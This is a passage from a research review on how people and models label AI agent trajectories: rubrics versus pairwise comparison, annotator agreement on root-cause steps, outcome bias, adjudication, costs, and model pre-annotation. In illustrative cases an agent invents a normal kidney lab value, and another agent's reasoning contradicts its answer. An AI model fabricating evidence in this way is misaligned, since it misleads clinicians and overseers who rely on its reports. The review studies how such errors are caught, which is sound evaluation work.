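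An annotator choosing between two runs must also weigh different qualities against each other. Suppose one clinical agent picks the right database at once but keeps repeating a failed request, while another starts with the wrong database, notices and recovers well. One doctor might prefer the first run and another the second, even if they agree about every step. The answers in *JudgmentBench* were meant to differ in a simpler way, with all six qualities rising and falling together. The researchers also created some answers with mixed strengths, and comparison still beat rubric scoring on these, by 58% to 45%, but GPT-5.4 made those judgements, not lawyers.

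Mixed strengths can even make one person's preferences go round in a circle. In this hypothetical example, a doctor rates three runs from 1 to 3 on each criterion:

| Run | Tool choice | Error recovery | Use of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the doctor always prefers the run that wins on more criteria, D beats C, E beats D, and C beats E. A reward model gives each run a single number, and no three numbers can reproduce those preferences. The rubric scores would at least show the developer where the conflict comes from.

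Rubrics, like reference solutions, can penalise an agent for taking a different but sound route. Law examiners face this problem too. Nagl describes an exam solution in which the student's answer to one question determines whether the next one arises. An agent's choices can also make later rubric items irrelevant. Suppose a rubric gives four points for choosing a suitable antibiotic and six for checking kidney function and adjusting the dose. If the agent sensibly chooses a drug that the kidneys don't clear, the dose doesn't need that adjustment. Scoring this 4 out of 10 would penalise a good decision, but 4 out of 4 would give full marks for much less work. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide in advance how to score that route.

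Errors that follow from earlier errors cause a similar problem. German examiners are not allowed to penalise a student again for reasoning that is wrong only because of an earlier mistake. Fan and colleagues carry errors forward, so later reasoning that depends on a mistake is penalised too. The examiners' rule seems better for a rubric that adds up points, because otherwise one early mistake could lose most of the points.

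### Making the comparison easier

Developers can give annotators less to read by pairing runs that start with the same steps. If two 60-step runs are identical for the first 40 steps, the annotator reads 80 steps instead of 120. The shared steps also cancel out of the preference formula, which leaves 40 unknown step rewards instead of 120. The rewrites in ToolComp differ even less, in only one step.

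*Co-ReAct* (2026) takes real runs by research agents and, at points where the agent had several options, collects what it calls expert rankings of the possible next actions. It then trains a model to write rubrics that reproduce those rankings, which turns the comparisons into reusable criteria. Whoever ranks single actions can't see where each one leads, as with Meta's message-by-message comparisons. Letting each branch run to the end solves this, but the result then also depends on later decisions, and an agent can follow a good decision with a bad one.

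Annotators can also judge each dimension separately, as long as they see the evidence for it. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) recruited 599 people online to compare the final actions of agents that handle private information, such as the emails they send. For each of 1,350 pairs, annotators marked whether each action leaked something sensitive, whether it left out something the task needed, and which action they preferred overall. Agreement was reasonable on preferences (kappa 0.606) and leaks (0.558), but low on omissions (0.120).

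Tamber and colleagues mostly attribute the low figure to the rarity of omissions, which annotators marked in 16.5% of responses. Rarity does raise the agreement expected by chance, but the annotators still barely exceeded that level. The paper's figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, a second did so only about a quarter of the time. A likely reason is that the annotators couldn't see the agent's tool calls or stored memories, so they had little way of knowing what it had found and left out.

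In *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), users choose the better of two research reports and can vote any step of either agent up or down. They can also answer "Both are bad", so the less misleading of two bad runs doesn't count as a good example.

*JudgmentBench* suggests using a rubric to guide the comparison. The annotator works through the criteria for both candidates and then chooses, and the criteria show what the choice was based on. Wang and colleagues had their two human annotators choose between trajectories this way, but did not test whether the annotators would have chosen differently without the rubric.

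It may be better still to use each method for the part of the evaluation it suits. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) had four experienced front-end engineers write rubrics for agents that turn design files into websites. The criteria refer to events a reader can find in the log, such as whether the agent created a file of shared design values before it built the components. Three language models scored the process against these rubrics from condensed logs, while people compared the finished websites in pairs. On the same 92 runs, the models agreed with each other more when they used the engineers' rubrics than when they used rubrics written by a language model (a kappa of 0.60 against 0.46).

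Domain experts can apply such rubrics themselves. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists scored full trajectories for how well the agent's behaviour reflected particular values. They used a fixed rubric and could count only observable behaviour, not what they thought the agent intended. A doctor could score the antibiotic runs the same way, with one criterion for whether a tool returned the kidney value and another for whether the dose suits the patient. If the doctor then had to choose between the two runs, the scores would already show that the agent in run B had made up its evidence.

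## How far do annotators agree, and where do they part?

Two people who read the same agent run usually agree on whether the agent succeeded, but they agree less reliably on which step ruined a failed run and what kind of mistake it was. Much of the evidence comes from three studies. In *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate students in AI judged whether agents had completed long desktop computer tasks. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators per run searched failed customer-service and coding runs for the root-cause step, called the "critical error step" in the paper. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science looked for root causes in longer runs.

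| Question | Annotators | Trajectory length | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the task? | AI graduate students (Hu and colleagues) | Up to about 150 steps | Cohen's kappa 0.77–0.88 |
| Did the agent complete the task? | Computer science graduate students (*OSReward*) | Up to 100 steps | 83.3% of pairs; alpha 0.797 |
| Which run is better? | Two annotators, background not given (Wang and colleagues) | 2–64 turns | Cohen's kappa 0.71–0.86 |
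| Is this step good, neutral or bad? | Computer science graduates (Fan and colleagues) | 8.5 steps on average | 89.1%; kappa 0.767 |
| Does this step contain an error? | Computer science undergraduates (Qi and colleagues, pilot study) | 27 steps on average | Fleiss' kappa 0.538 |
| Where is the first diagnostic error? | Three clinicians (the GLEAN study) | 3–8 steps | Kappa 0.78 |
| Which step was the root cause? (customer service) | Three trained annotators per run (Qi and colleagues) | 29 steps on average | 91.2% of pairs; Fleiss' kappa 0.91 |
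| Which step was the root cause? (coding) | As above | 120 steps on average | 66.7% of pairs; Fleiss' kappa 0.67 |
| Which step was the root cause? (mixed tasks) | Computer science postgraduates (Zhang and colleagues) | 156 steps on average | 40.3% of pairs |
| What category of error was it? (customer service) | Three trained annotators per run (Qi and colleagues) | 29 steps on average | 68.9% of pairs; Fleiss' kappa 0.41 |
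| What category of error was it? (coding) | As above | 120 steps on average | 52.4% of pairs; Fleiss' kappa 0.38 |

The statistics in the last column are not interchangeable. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to three or more annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha can also count near misses as partial agreement. All of them correct for chance, so the same raw agreement produces a lower value when one label dominates. Hu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 98.6% of the runs by OpenCUA-72B, an agent that almost always failed, and on 97.7% of the runs by another agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but kappa was lower for OpenCUA-72B (0.86 against 0.88).

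Two annotators who each pick a step at random in a 120-step run will almost never pick the same one, so correcting for chance barely changes the agreement score. The 66.7% match on coding runs gives a kappa of 0.67, and the 40.3% match in the longest runs would give about 0.4. On a yes-or-no question, a 40.3% match would be below the 50% expected from coin tosses.

*OSReward* describes its alpha as "calibrated", so that figure also needs caution. Three annotators read each of 1,128 runs and were unanimous on 75% of them. With the benchmark's final mix of 43% successes and 57% failures, the ordinary formula would give an alpha of about 0.66.

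### Root causes in long runs

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs from five sources, 685 of them from a travel-planning benchmark. Many runs came from teams of agents with separate roles, such as a planner, several workers and a verifier. The root-cause step came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed it.

Each annotator read the task, the full history and the evaluator's verdict. They then named the responsible role and the root-cause step, and wrote a reason that cited the log. This typically took 30 to 40 minutes. A language model supplied factual summaries to help annotators navigate the material, but did not suggest causes.

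In the main round, 294 runs had more than one annotator, which gives 310 pairs of labels. The annotators named the same role in 66.1% of pairs.

| Pairs of annotators | Same step | 1–5 steps apart | 6–20 steps apart | More than 20 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 310 | 40.3% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 38.1% |
| The 205 who blamed the same role | 59.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 24.4% |
| The 105 who blamed different roles | 3.8% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 64.8% |

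Only 31 of the 185 mismatched pairs were within five steps of each other. Annotators in the other pairs had usually formed different accounts of why the run failed, rather than seeing the same mistake and differing over exactly where it began. Annotators who blamed different roles were a median of 42 steps apart.

In an earlier calibration round on 100 runs, the same pool of annotators chose the same step in 24.7% of pairs, and practice may have helped raise that to 40.3%. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues improved how annotators navigated the logs, searched for causes and recorded evidence, but kept the definition of a root cause. If these changes explain the rise, some of the early disagreement came from people overlooking evidence. However, the two rounds used different runs, so the second batch may have been easier.

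Because annotators often disagree, an automated method's score is better compared with human agreement than with 100%. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested found the exact reference step in 24.1% of runs. On the 294 runs with several annotators, it matched a randomly chosen human label 23.5% of the time, while a second human matched the first about 40% of the time. The method is therefore well short of a person, but by about 17 points rather than the 76 that separate it from a perfect score.

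Noisy labels can still be used to rank methods. In one study, researchers repeated a comparison of methods 10,000 times, each time drawing one of the available human labels for every run, and the same method came first every time. This supports the ranking, but this test can't detect a mistake that the annotators share.

### Do finer questions and longer runs lower agreement?

The table doesn't show agreement falling as questions get finer. *OSReward*'s annotators had two options per run and matched in 83.3% of pairs, while Qi and colleagues' annotators had about 29 steps to choose from in a customer-service run and matched in 91.2%.

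Qi and colleagues also asked the same people several questions about the same runs, which is a fairer test. Besides the step, annotators labelled the phase of work in which the error arose (planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification) and what the error contradicted (the task, the earlier history or the step itself). In customer service, they agreed less on how to classify the error than on where it occurred, with kappas of 0.91 for the step, 0.73 for the phase and 0.41 for the contradiction. The contradiction question had only three options, and the third almost never appeared in the final labels.

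One of their customer-service runs shows why. A customer with $200 to spend wants a business-class upgrade. Upgrading both flights costs $408, so the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152. The airline doesn't allow this, because every flight in a reservation must share a cabin class. The TRAJDEBUG software classified this as a planning error. An annotator could just as reasonably call it a reasoning error, because the agent drew the wrong conclusion about what the policy allowed.

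The category figures for coding are less trustworthy. With three categories, chance agreement on Fleiss' kappa is at least one third, so a 52.4% match can't produce a kappa above about 0.29, yet the reported value is 0.38. Either one figure is wrong or the two come from different sets of labels, but agreement was poor on both measures.

In a pilot study, three computer science undergraduates marked errors in 50 failed runs and then decided whether the agent had repaired each error, kept relying on it or never used it again. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.538 on spotting errors and 0.378 on what happened to them afterwards. The second question is harder because the annotator has to follow the error through the rest of the run. Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed much more closely on step quality, with a kappa of 0.767, but they had shorter runs, official solutions for the harder tasks and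 a rule that settled many labels automatically.

Trajectory length seems to explain disagreement better than the fineness of the labels does. The match rate on the root-cause step falls from 91.2% at 29 steps to 66.7% at 120 and 40.3% at 156. The 66.7% figure leaves out 24 of the 110 coding runs that Qi and colleagues annotated, because no two annotators chose the same step in those runs. Including them lowers the match rate to about 52%.

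The delay between an error and its visible effects may also help explain why annotators disagree. In the failed runs that Hu and colleagues studied, errors became visible a median of 17 steps after the step that caused them, and often only at the end of the run. An annotator who starts from the visible failure has to search backwards through the steps in between.

Longer runs also differ from shorter ones in their tasks and in the help annotators received. For customer service, Qi and colleagues told annotators exactly which conditions the final database had failed to meet and showed them three models' proposed answers. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had the evaluator's verdict but no proposed answers. Li and colleagues' annotators, who traced each coding failure back from the failing test, reached a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.67 on Qi and colleagues' coding runs. Length probably makes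 agreement harder, but isolating its effect would require the same annotators to label short and long runs of the same kind of task under the same rules.

### Doctors and lawyers

There is less evidence about domain experts, and little of it concerns complete agent trajectories. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, three geriatricians, each with more than five years' experience, rated 300 short pieces of written reasoning apiece about how ill an elderly patient was. The reasoning contained no tool calls. The doctors used five-point scales for evidence, traceability (whether the conclusion followed from the steps), severity of hallucination and overall professionalism.

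Two doctors' rankings correlated moderately (0.30 to 0.49) with a language model's quality score, which the doctors couldn't see, on every scale except hallucination. The third doctor's ratings followed the score less closely, and the paper attributes this to a "more idiosyncratic evaluation style". That may be right, but the third doctor wasn't necessarily wrong and might have been stricter about something that the other two missed and the score didn't capture.

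These correlations are also weak evidence of how far the doctors agreed with each other. Two people's ratings can each correlate 0.4 with the same score and not correlate with each other at all. For one published case, a 95-year-old man with chest pain and several other conditions, the doctors' average rating was 3.67 out of 5 for the reasoning with the highest automatic score, 2.67 for the middle one and 3.33 for the lowest.

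Ratings of hallucination followed the automatic score least closely. The paper suggests this is because raters have to find a specific factual error to judge hallucination, but can judge professionalism from an overall impression.

Lawyers agreed much more closely in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. Seven Korean lawyers, working in two groups that could not communicate, checked model-written reasoning against the issues in the court's judgment, and the groups reached an alpha of 0.87. Under the instructions for borderline answers, an argument counted as raised if it was legally equivalent to the one in the judgment, but amounts of money and the start date for interest had to match exactly.

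Three features of the study made agreement easier. The researchers excluded cases that depended on a judge's discretion, such as compensation for pain and suffering. The rubric included what the court had decided, so the lawyers didn't have to decide it themselves. The alpha measures agreement on a ten-point total. Half of that total depends on whether the model predicted the court's final order, so two groups could disagree about several smaller issues and still give similar totals.

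The doctors gave general impressions while the lawyers checked answers against a list, so the contrast doesn't show that lawyers agree more than doctors do. The clinicians in the GLEAN study had a more specific task, finding the first diagnostic error, and their kappa was 0.78, although they could all see the same confidence scores.

### Why careful annotators choose different steps

Annotators sometimes disagree because of how software divides the log into steps. In one 223-step run from *LongRCA Bench*, a team of agents plans a three-day trip with a budget of $1,200. The accommodation agent treats the nightly prices in its search results as totals for two nights. It then records five properties in a single output, which the log splits into steps 73 to 77.

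The official root cause is step 73, where the agent records the first property, but the team doesn't choose the property until step 74. Two nights at $317 plus $596 for flights bring the trip to $1,230 before food. An annotator who chose step 74 would have understood the mistake and still count as disagreeing. Scoring near misses as correct would fix this, but only a tenth of the pairs in that study were one to five steps apart, so unclear boundaries explain few of the mismatches.

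It can also be unclear which agent is responsible for a step. In one coding run, step 133 is logged under the computer terminal's name, but the message relays another agent's report that it has finished. In the official label, the agent that wrote the report is at fault. An annotator who relied on the name in the log would blame the terminal.

A failure can also have several defensible causes. In the travel run, a verifier later approves the budget, and a manager corrects a different sum without noticing the hotel price. An annotator might reasonably blame the verifier, whose job was to catch such errors, but under Zhang and colleagues' rules, the blame goes to the step that introduced the mistake. Rules can't help when no single step was decisive, as in 30 of the 47 coding runs that Shen and colleagues restarted from different points. Even careful annotators will disagree if they must name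 one step in such a run. According to Zhang and colleagues, another benchmark, MP-Bench, accepts several plausible steps instead.

Annotators also disagree when there are several good ways to do a task. Suppose the clinical agent finds last month's kidney result in the hospital record. One doctor might accept it for a stable patient, while another might always want a new blood test before prescribing this antibiotic. They would label the same step +1 and −1, and a guideline without a limit on how old a result can be would not resolve the disagreement.

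Habits like these can be specific to one team. Hofer, Bernstein and colleagues (2000), in *Discussion Between Reviewers Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review of Hospital Quality*, had doctors work in pairs to review the records of patients harmed in hospital. Even before they discussed a case, doctors in the same pair agreed with each other more than with doctors in other pairs. Working together had apparently given each pair its own standard. An annotation team in one hospital or law firm could also develop its own standard, and a high kappa within that team would then not mean that its members agreed with another team.

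### Knowing how the run ended

Annotators who look for root causes know that the run failed. Doctors who review each other's work also often know that the case went badly, and medical researchers have measured how much this knowledge affects their reviews.

In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the outcome, so that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. Each reviewer saw one version and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

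The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The care was identical in both versions, so the reviewers were partly judging the outcome. The effect was clear in 15 of the 21 cases.

The reviewers used their own sense of reasonable practice, and explicit criteria might have reduced the effect. Still, the same thing could happen with agents. In trajectory B of the antibiotic case, the agent invents a normal kidney value. An annotator may overlook the invention or treat it as a small lapse if the patient's kidneys turn out to be normal, but the same sentence looks reckless if they turn out to be failing.

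Knowing the outcome can also raise agreement without improving the labels. Two annotators who know that a test failed will both look for steps related to that test, and both may overlook an equally bad decision that happened to do no harm.

Annotators can't trace the cause of a failure without knowing what failed, so the outcome can't be hidden for every question. But an interface that reveals the run step by step can collect ratings of each step first, then show the result and ask about causes. Researchers could also copy Caplan and colleagues' design and give two groups of annotators the same run with different endings to measure how much the ending affects their labels.

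### How teams settle disagreements

A training set usually needs one label per item, so someone has to settle disagreements, a step called adjudication. Qi and colleagues took a majority vote among three annotators, Hu and colleagues asked a third annotator to resolve disagreements between two, and Fan and colleagues had their two annotators resolve disagreements through discussion. In *LongRCA Bench*, two experts reviewed conflicting labels against the log and the annotators' written reasons.

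Adjudication can correct oversights, especially when annotators must cite evidence. But the dataset records only one step number per run, whether annotators agreed on it immediately or argued over it at length. A model trained on the data treats both labels as equally certain. Releasing the individual labels and reasons alongside the final label would show which ones were disputed.

The finished dataset also does not show how many items initially had only one annotator. In the main round of *LongRCA Bench*, 747 of the 1,041 runs had a single annotator. A final quality check covered every run, but a reviewer checking whether a label is well supported may accept one they would not have chosen themselves.

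Teams also discard the runs they can't settle. Zhang and colleagues removed 60 of 1,200 runs for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. *OSReward* had senior reviewers examine the 282 runs on which annotators disagreed, and dropped 109 runs that still had quality problems. Qi and colleagues excluded 24 of their 110 coding runs. Discarding such runs makes sense for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but agents in ordinary use will still produce ambiguous runs, and agreement on those is likely to be lower than the published figures.

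Discussion can bring annotators into agreement with each other without bringing them much closer to annotators outside the discussion. In Hofer and colleagues' study, pairs of doctors discussed each record and rated it again. The reliability of their quality ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between doctors from different pairs. A team can therefore test its adjudicated labels by having a second, separate group adjudicate a sample and comparing the final labels.

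### Why agreement doesn't prove correctness

Labels can be wrong even after they pass review. When *OSReward*'s senior reviewers re-examined 373 runs for a harder version of the benchmark, they found 18 with the wrong verdict. All 18 had already passed either a unanimous vote by three annotators or a review by two senior researchers. Annotators had only to judge whether the agent had succeeded, which is the easiest question in the table to check.

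Root causes are harder to verify. In the travel run, the official root-cause label is the misread hotel price, which did push the trip over budget. But the evaluator that marked the run as a failure reported breaches of common sense and never ran the budget test, so its verdict doesn't show that the price error was the reason for the recorded failure. Even if ten annotators all chose step 73, their agreement wouldn't resolve that doubt. Zhang and colleagues state that their agreement figures don't estimate the accuracy of the labels.

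Shared training can also produce shared mistakes. Annotators who all studied computing might accept the same wrong drug dose, and their kappa would still be high. The lawyers' alpha of 0.87 shows that they read the rubric in the same way, not whether the rubric was complete. A language model extracted the rubric from the court's judgment and the researchers then corrected it, so an issue that both the model and the researchers missed would not lower the alpha.

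Testing whether annotations are correct requires evidence from outside them, such as Shen and colleagues' restarts. Researchers can also plant an error at a known step and check whether annotators find it. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark, Who&When Pro, of 12,326 runs with planted errors, though people reviewed only 100 of them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Hu and colleagues report that the errors in existing training sets for computer-use agents are mostly low-level slips such as invalid clicks, while 57.3% of the root causes in their own agents' failures were errors of planning or perception.

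## What does the labelling cost, and how much of it can models do?

Second readings and adjudication make labels more trustworthy, but they repeat the slowest part of the job, reading the trajectory. A few teams have recorded how long this takes.

For the Who&When dataset, presented in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts in AI agents find the agent and the step at fault in 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The experts spent 84.3 hours in total (30.9, 30.2 and 23.2), or about 27.5 minutes per run. They divided the runs among themselves, discussed the labels they were unsure of, then checked one another's work. If an agent had searched the web, they had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

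Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected more detailed labels for *TRAIL*. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked every error in 148 runs, with its category, evidence and severity, and also rated each run as a whole. Pisupati and colleagues cite this study as taking about two hours per coding run. That figure is correct only as a total for everyone involved, because the first annotator took 40 minutes and four rounds of checking took 20 minutes each. Nobody checked facts outside the log, which would have added more time.

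The table converts the recorded times into money at two hourly rates.

| Dataset | What the annotators did | Person-minutes per run | At $20 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | Found the agent and step at fault | 27.5 | $9 | $69 |
| Deshpande and colleagues, web research | Marked all errors, with four checks | 110 | $37 | $275 |
| Deshpande and colleagues, coding | As above | 120 | $40 | $300 |
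| Pisupati and colleagues, customer service | Judged errors that a model had flagged | 20 | $7 | $50 |
| Pisupati and colleagues, coding | As above | 30 | $10 | $75 |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Found the root cause | 30–40 per annotator | $10–13 | $75–100 |

All of these annotators came from computing, and none was working as a doctor or lawyer. The last column applies a professional's rate to the minutes these annotators took, but a professional might need a different amount of time.

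The number of steps in a run is a poor guide to how long it takes to label. In TRAIL, web-research runs averaged 8.3 steps and coding runs 32.6, yet the first annotator needed 30 minutes for a web-research run and 40 for a coding run. That is 3.6 minutes per step for web research and 1.2 for coding. A step that returns a long web page takes longer to judge than one that lists the files in a folder, so a budget based on a fixed price per step could be wrong by a factor of three.

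Checking the labels took 80 of the 120 minutes that TRAIL spent on a coding run. Reviewers changed the labels on 5% to 6% of steps in the 63 runs for which Deshpande and colleagues report the results of this check. That much checking makes sense for a benchmark with a few hundred runs, which needs clean labels, but a developer collecting training data might do better to spend the time on more runs.

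Labels can also cost very little. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of several datasets at a flat $20 an hour and arrives at about $38 per run for TRAIL and $9.20 for Who&When. (The paper describes the 27.5 minutes in Who&When as the time per annotator, but it is the total for all three, so the $9.20 is correct.) The hourly rate seems low for software engineers and AI researchers. For MAST, a dataset of failures by teams of agents, a language model did most of the labelling, for an average of $1.80 per run in fees. People also did some checking, but nobody estimated its cost.

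MAADBench costs nothing per label because its tasks are artificial. Agents solve puzzles in a simulated escape room, for example by picking the working thermometer over a broken one and calculating a new reading. The program that generates the room also determines the correct result of every action, so it can label each one automatically. These labels catch mistakes that checking only the outcome would miss. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. But the method works only when a program can generate the right answer, which rules out questions such as whether a frail patient needs a scan.

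Even with more realistic tasks, a program can often check the outcome, so people need to judge only what the program can't. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the data in a simulated device before and after a run to check whether it changed as the task required, and uses LLM judges with rubrics to assess the process.

### What 1,000 pairs would cost

Suppose a developer wants preference labels on 1,000 pairs of trajectories, with two annotators per pair and 25 minutes per trajectory, the middle of the range in Counsel, the dataset by Pisupati and colleagues:

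1,000 pairs × 2 trajectories × 2 annotators × 25 minutes = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,670 hours

This labelling costs about $33,000 at $20 an hour and $250,000 at $150, an assumed rate for a doctor or lawyer. The total is proportional to the rate, so hiring specialists at $300 an hour would raise it to about $500,000.

| Version | Hours | At $20 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,667 | $33,000 | $250,000 |
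| A second annotator on only 10% of pairs | 917 | $18,000 | $138,000 |
| 40 minutes per trajectory | 2,667 | $53,000 | $400,000 |
| 120 person-minutes per trajectory, as for coding runs in TRAIL | 4,000 | $80,000 | $600,000 |
| Four runs per task, each read once and compared in all six pairs | 556 | $11,000 | $83,000 |

The hourly rate affects the bill most, changing it by a factor of 7.5, so it makes sense to decide first which judgements need an expert. If only one of the two annotators is a doctor, the bill is about $142,000 instead of $250,000, but the two may then disagree because they know different things.

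The next largest saving comes from using each reading in several comparisons. Four runs at the same task make six pairs, so an annotator who reads all four can supply six preferences. These are less informative than six preferences on unrelated pairs, because a consistent annotator's choices all follow from a single ranking. Comparing four long runs also takes a good memory or good notes.

The 25-minute figure is the least certain assumption. It comes from data scientists checking errors a model had already flagged, which is a different task from choosing between two runs. A doctor might be faster, skimming the database calls and going straight to the clinical decisions, or slower, because the log format is unfamiliar. Timing five doctors on ten trajectories each would cost a few thousand dollars and would answer the question for that project. The estimate also leaves out recruitment, training,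 writing the rubric and resolving disagreements.

For comparison, the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two finished answers. At that speed, two lawyers could judge 1,000 pairs of outputs in about 64 hours, for $9,600. Judging the trajectories would cost about 26 times as much. This comparison understates the cost of output labels a little, because those lawyers saw each answer more than once, but the gap is so large that a developer needs a specific reason to pay for trajectory labels.

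### Models that flag errors for people to check

A model can go through every run first and flag suspicious steps for a person to check. Counsel measures how good these flags are. One agent attempted customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and another attempted those and some data-analysis tasks from the DA-Code benchmark. Pisupati and colleagues then had two open-weight models from 2025 judge the runs: Qwen3-235B, and GPT-OSS-120B at both low and high reasoning effort. For each step, the judge received only what the agent had known at that point, then wrote a short critique and decided whether the step contained an error.

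The three data scientists, who could read the whole run, gave each flag one of three labels. "Spot on" meant that the step was wrong for the reason given. The second label was for flags with the correct location but poor reasoning, and the third was for steps the judge should not have flagged. There was no label for a wrong location with good reasoning, because the reasoning would then explain an error that didn't exist. All three data scientists labelled the same 15 runs, with an agreement alpha of 0.78, and divided up the rest. They judged 1,131 flags in 225 runs.

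| Judge | Flags | Spot on | Right step, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |

Pisupati and colleagues report that the strongest judge agreed with people about 88% of the time on location and 65% on reasoning. The rates pooled over all runs are slightly lower. Qwen3-235B got the location right in 87% of its flags and both the location and the reasoning right in 60%. For GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, the rates were 84% and 58%.

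Qwen3-235B has the best percentages partly because it flagged so little. It put 216 flags in the right place, compared with 362 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. A developer who wants to find as many errors as possible should probably choose GPT-OSS-120B at high effort and accept more false alarms. Low reasoning effort seems to cost more overall, because two in five of its flags wasted a person's time, which is far more expensive than the extra computation.

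Counsel can't show how many errors every judge missed, because the annotators read only runs with at least one flag and judged only the flagged steps. If both agents attempted every customer-service task and one attempted every data task, there were 280 runs, so about 55 had no flags and nobody read them. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset measures the judges' precision (the share of their flags that were right) but not their recall (the share of real errors they found).

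This is a serious gap for expert work. A judge model that lacks the tax rule behind Anna's deadline would not flag its absence, so a tax adviser who checks only the flags would miss the omission too. The adviser would only be rejecting false alarms, which is less valuable than finding errors the judge missed.

Developers can measure the gap by having people read a random sample of trajectories without seeing the flags. One annotator could read 200 of the 2,000 trajectories in the cost estimate in about 83 hours, for $1,700 at $20 an hour or $12,500 at $150. If the judge had missed a serious error in 20 of the 200, the true rate across all 2,000 would probably be between 6% and 14%, which is precise enough to decide whether to trust the flags.

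It is also unclear how much time flagging saves. Annotators in Counsel spent 20 to 30 minutes on each run, and the first annotator in TRAIL spent 30 to 40 minutes finding every error without help. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people still had to read most of the run to judge a flag in context.

### Models that draft labels for people to correct

A model can fill in the whole form instead of flagging errors, and a person then corrects it. This is called pre-annotation. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) built a tool for it. Annotrace converts logs from six formats into a list of steps. The annotator describes the aim in a line, such as finding the step that led to a wrong answer. A model then reads ten sample runs and proposes up to three questions, each with up to four possible labels. The annotator edits these, and the model answers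 them for each run. The annotator can change any answer, and the tool records whether a person or a model produced each answer.

Drafting takes three to five seconds per run and costs a fraction of a cent per call. Huang and colleagues report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82 between two models, which disagreed on two of 22 answers. The study doesn't compare the models' answers with human labels or measure whether the drafts made annotators faster or changed their answers.

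One of its examples shows how a draft could mislead an annotator. A team of agents has to identify an actor who owns a radio or television station, and it correctly names Bill McCutcheon. One agent has to confirm that McCutcheon is an actor. It writes "software engineer" in its reasoning but answers "yes". If a draft marked this step as correct, an annotator who looked only at the question and the answer would have no reason to change it.

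*Failure as a Process*, the study of coding runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, may be the largest use of pre-annotation on agent trajectories so far. The two annotators' kappas on the failed runs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. The annotators still read the complete runs, so the drafts could save them searching and writing, but not reading. At 30 minutes per reading, two readings of the 1,184 failed runs would take 1,184 hours.

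Those kappas are higher than most in comparable work. Li and colleagues' annotators, who traced failures in coding runs without a model's draft, reached 0.73 on the root-cause step. Clearer definitions or easier runs could explain the difference, but a shared draft would also raise agreement, because two people who accept the same suggestion agree automatically.

This effect is known as anchoring, and a made-up example shows how large it could be. Suppose a draft labels 20 out of 100 steps wrongly, and each annotator leaves the 80 correct labels alone but notices only half of the wrong ones.

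| | Steps |
|---|---|
| The draft is right and both annotators keep it | 80 |
| The draft is wrong and both correct it | 5 |
| The draft is wrong and only one corrects it | 10 |
| The draft is wrong and neither corrects it | 5 |

The annotators agree on 90 of the 100 steps, a high rate, even though each missed half of the model's mistakes. If they discuss the ten disagreements and settle every one correctly, five of the model's mistakes remain in the labels, and no agreement statistic will show them. A developer who then uses the labels to test that model as a judge will count those five mistakes as correct answers.

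Some indirect evidence suggests that this happens with trajectories. The group who relabelled some of Fan and colleagues' runs without seeing the models' labels differed from the original labels on 16% of steps, whereas reviewers in TRAIL, who started from another person's labels, changed only 5% to 6%. The two datasets use different labels, so the gap doesn't measure anchoring, but we would expect such a gap if people tend to leave existing labels alone. The corrected verdict on the Porsche search in Rosset and colleagues' study shows that a model's influence isn't always harmful.

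None of these studies randomly assigned annotators to work with or without a draft, which would be the obvious test. A team could withhold the drafts on a random tenth of its runs and compare the labels. It could also plant a few wrong suggestions and count how many end up in the final labels. Either would cost little compared with the labelling itself. Until someone does this, it is safest for annotators to record their own judgement before seeing the model's, although this gives up some of the time saved.

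### Models that replace annotators

Early results for fully automatic labelling were poor. Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on the failed runs in Who&When. At best, the models named the agent at fault in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. In TRAIL, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on finding errors and categorising them correctly. Some coding runs were too long for o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to process.

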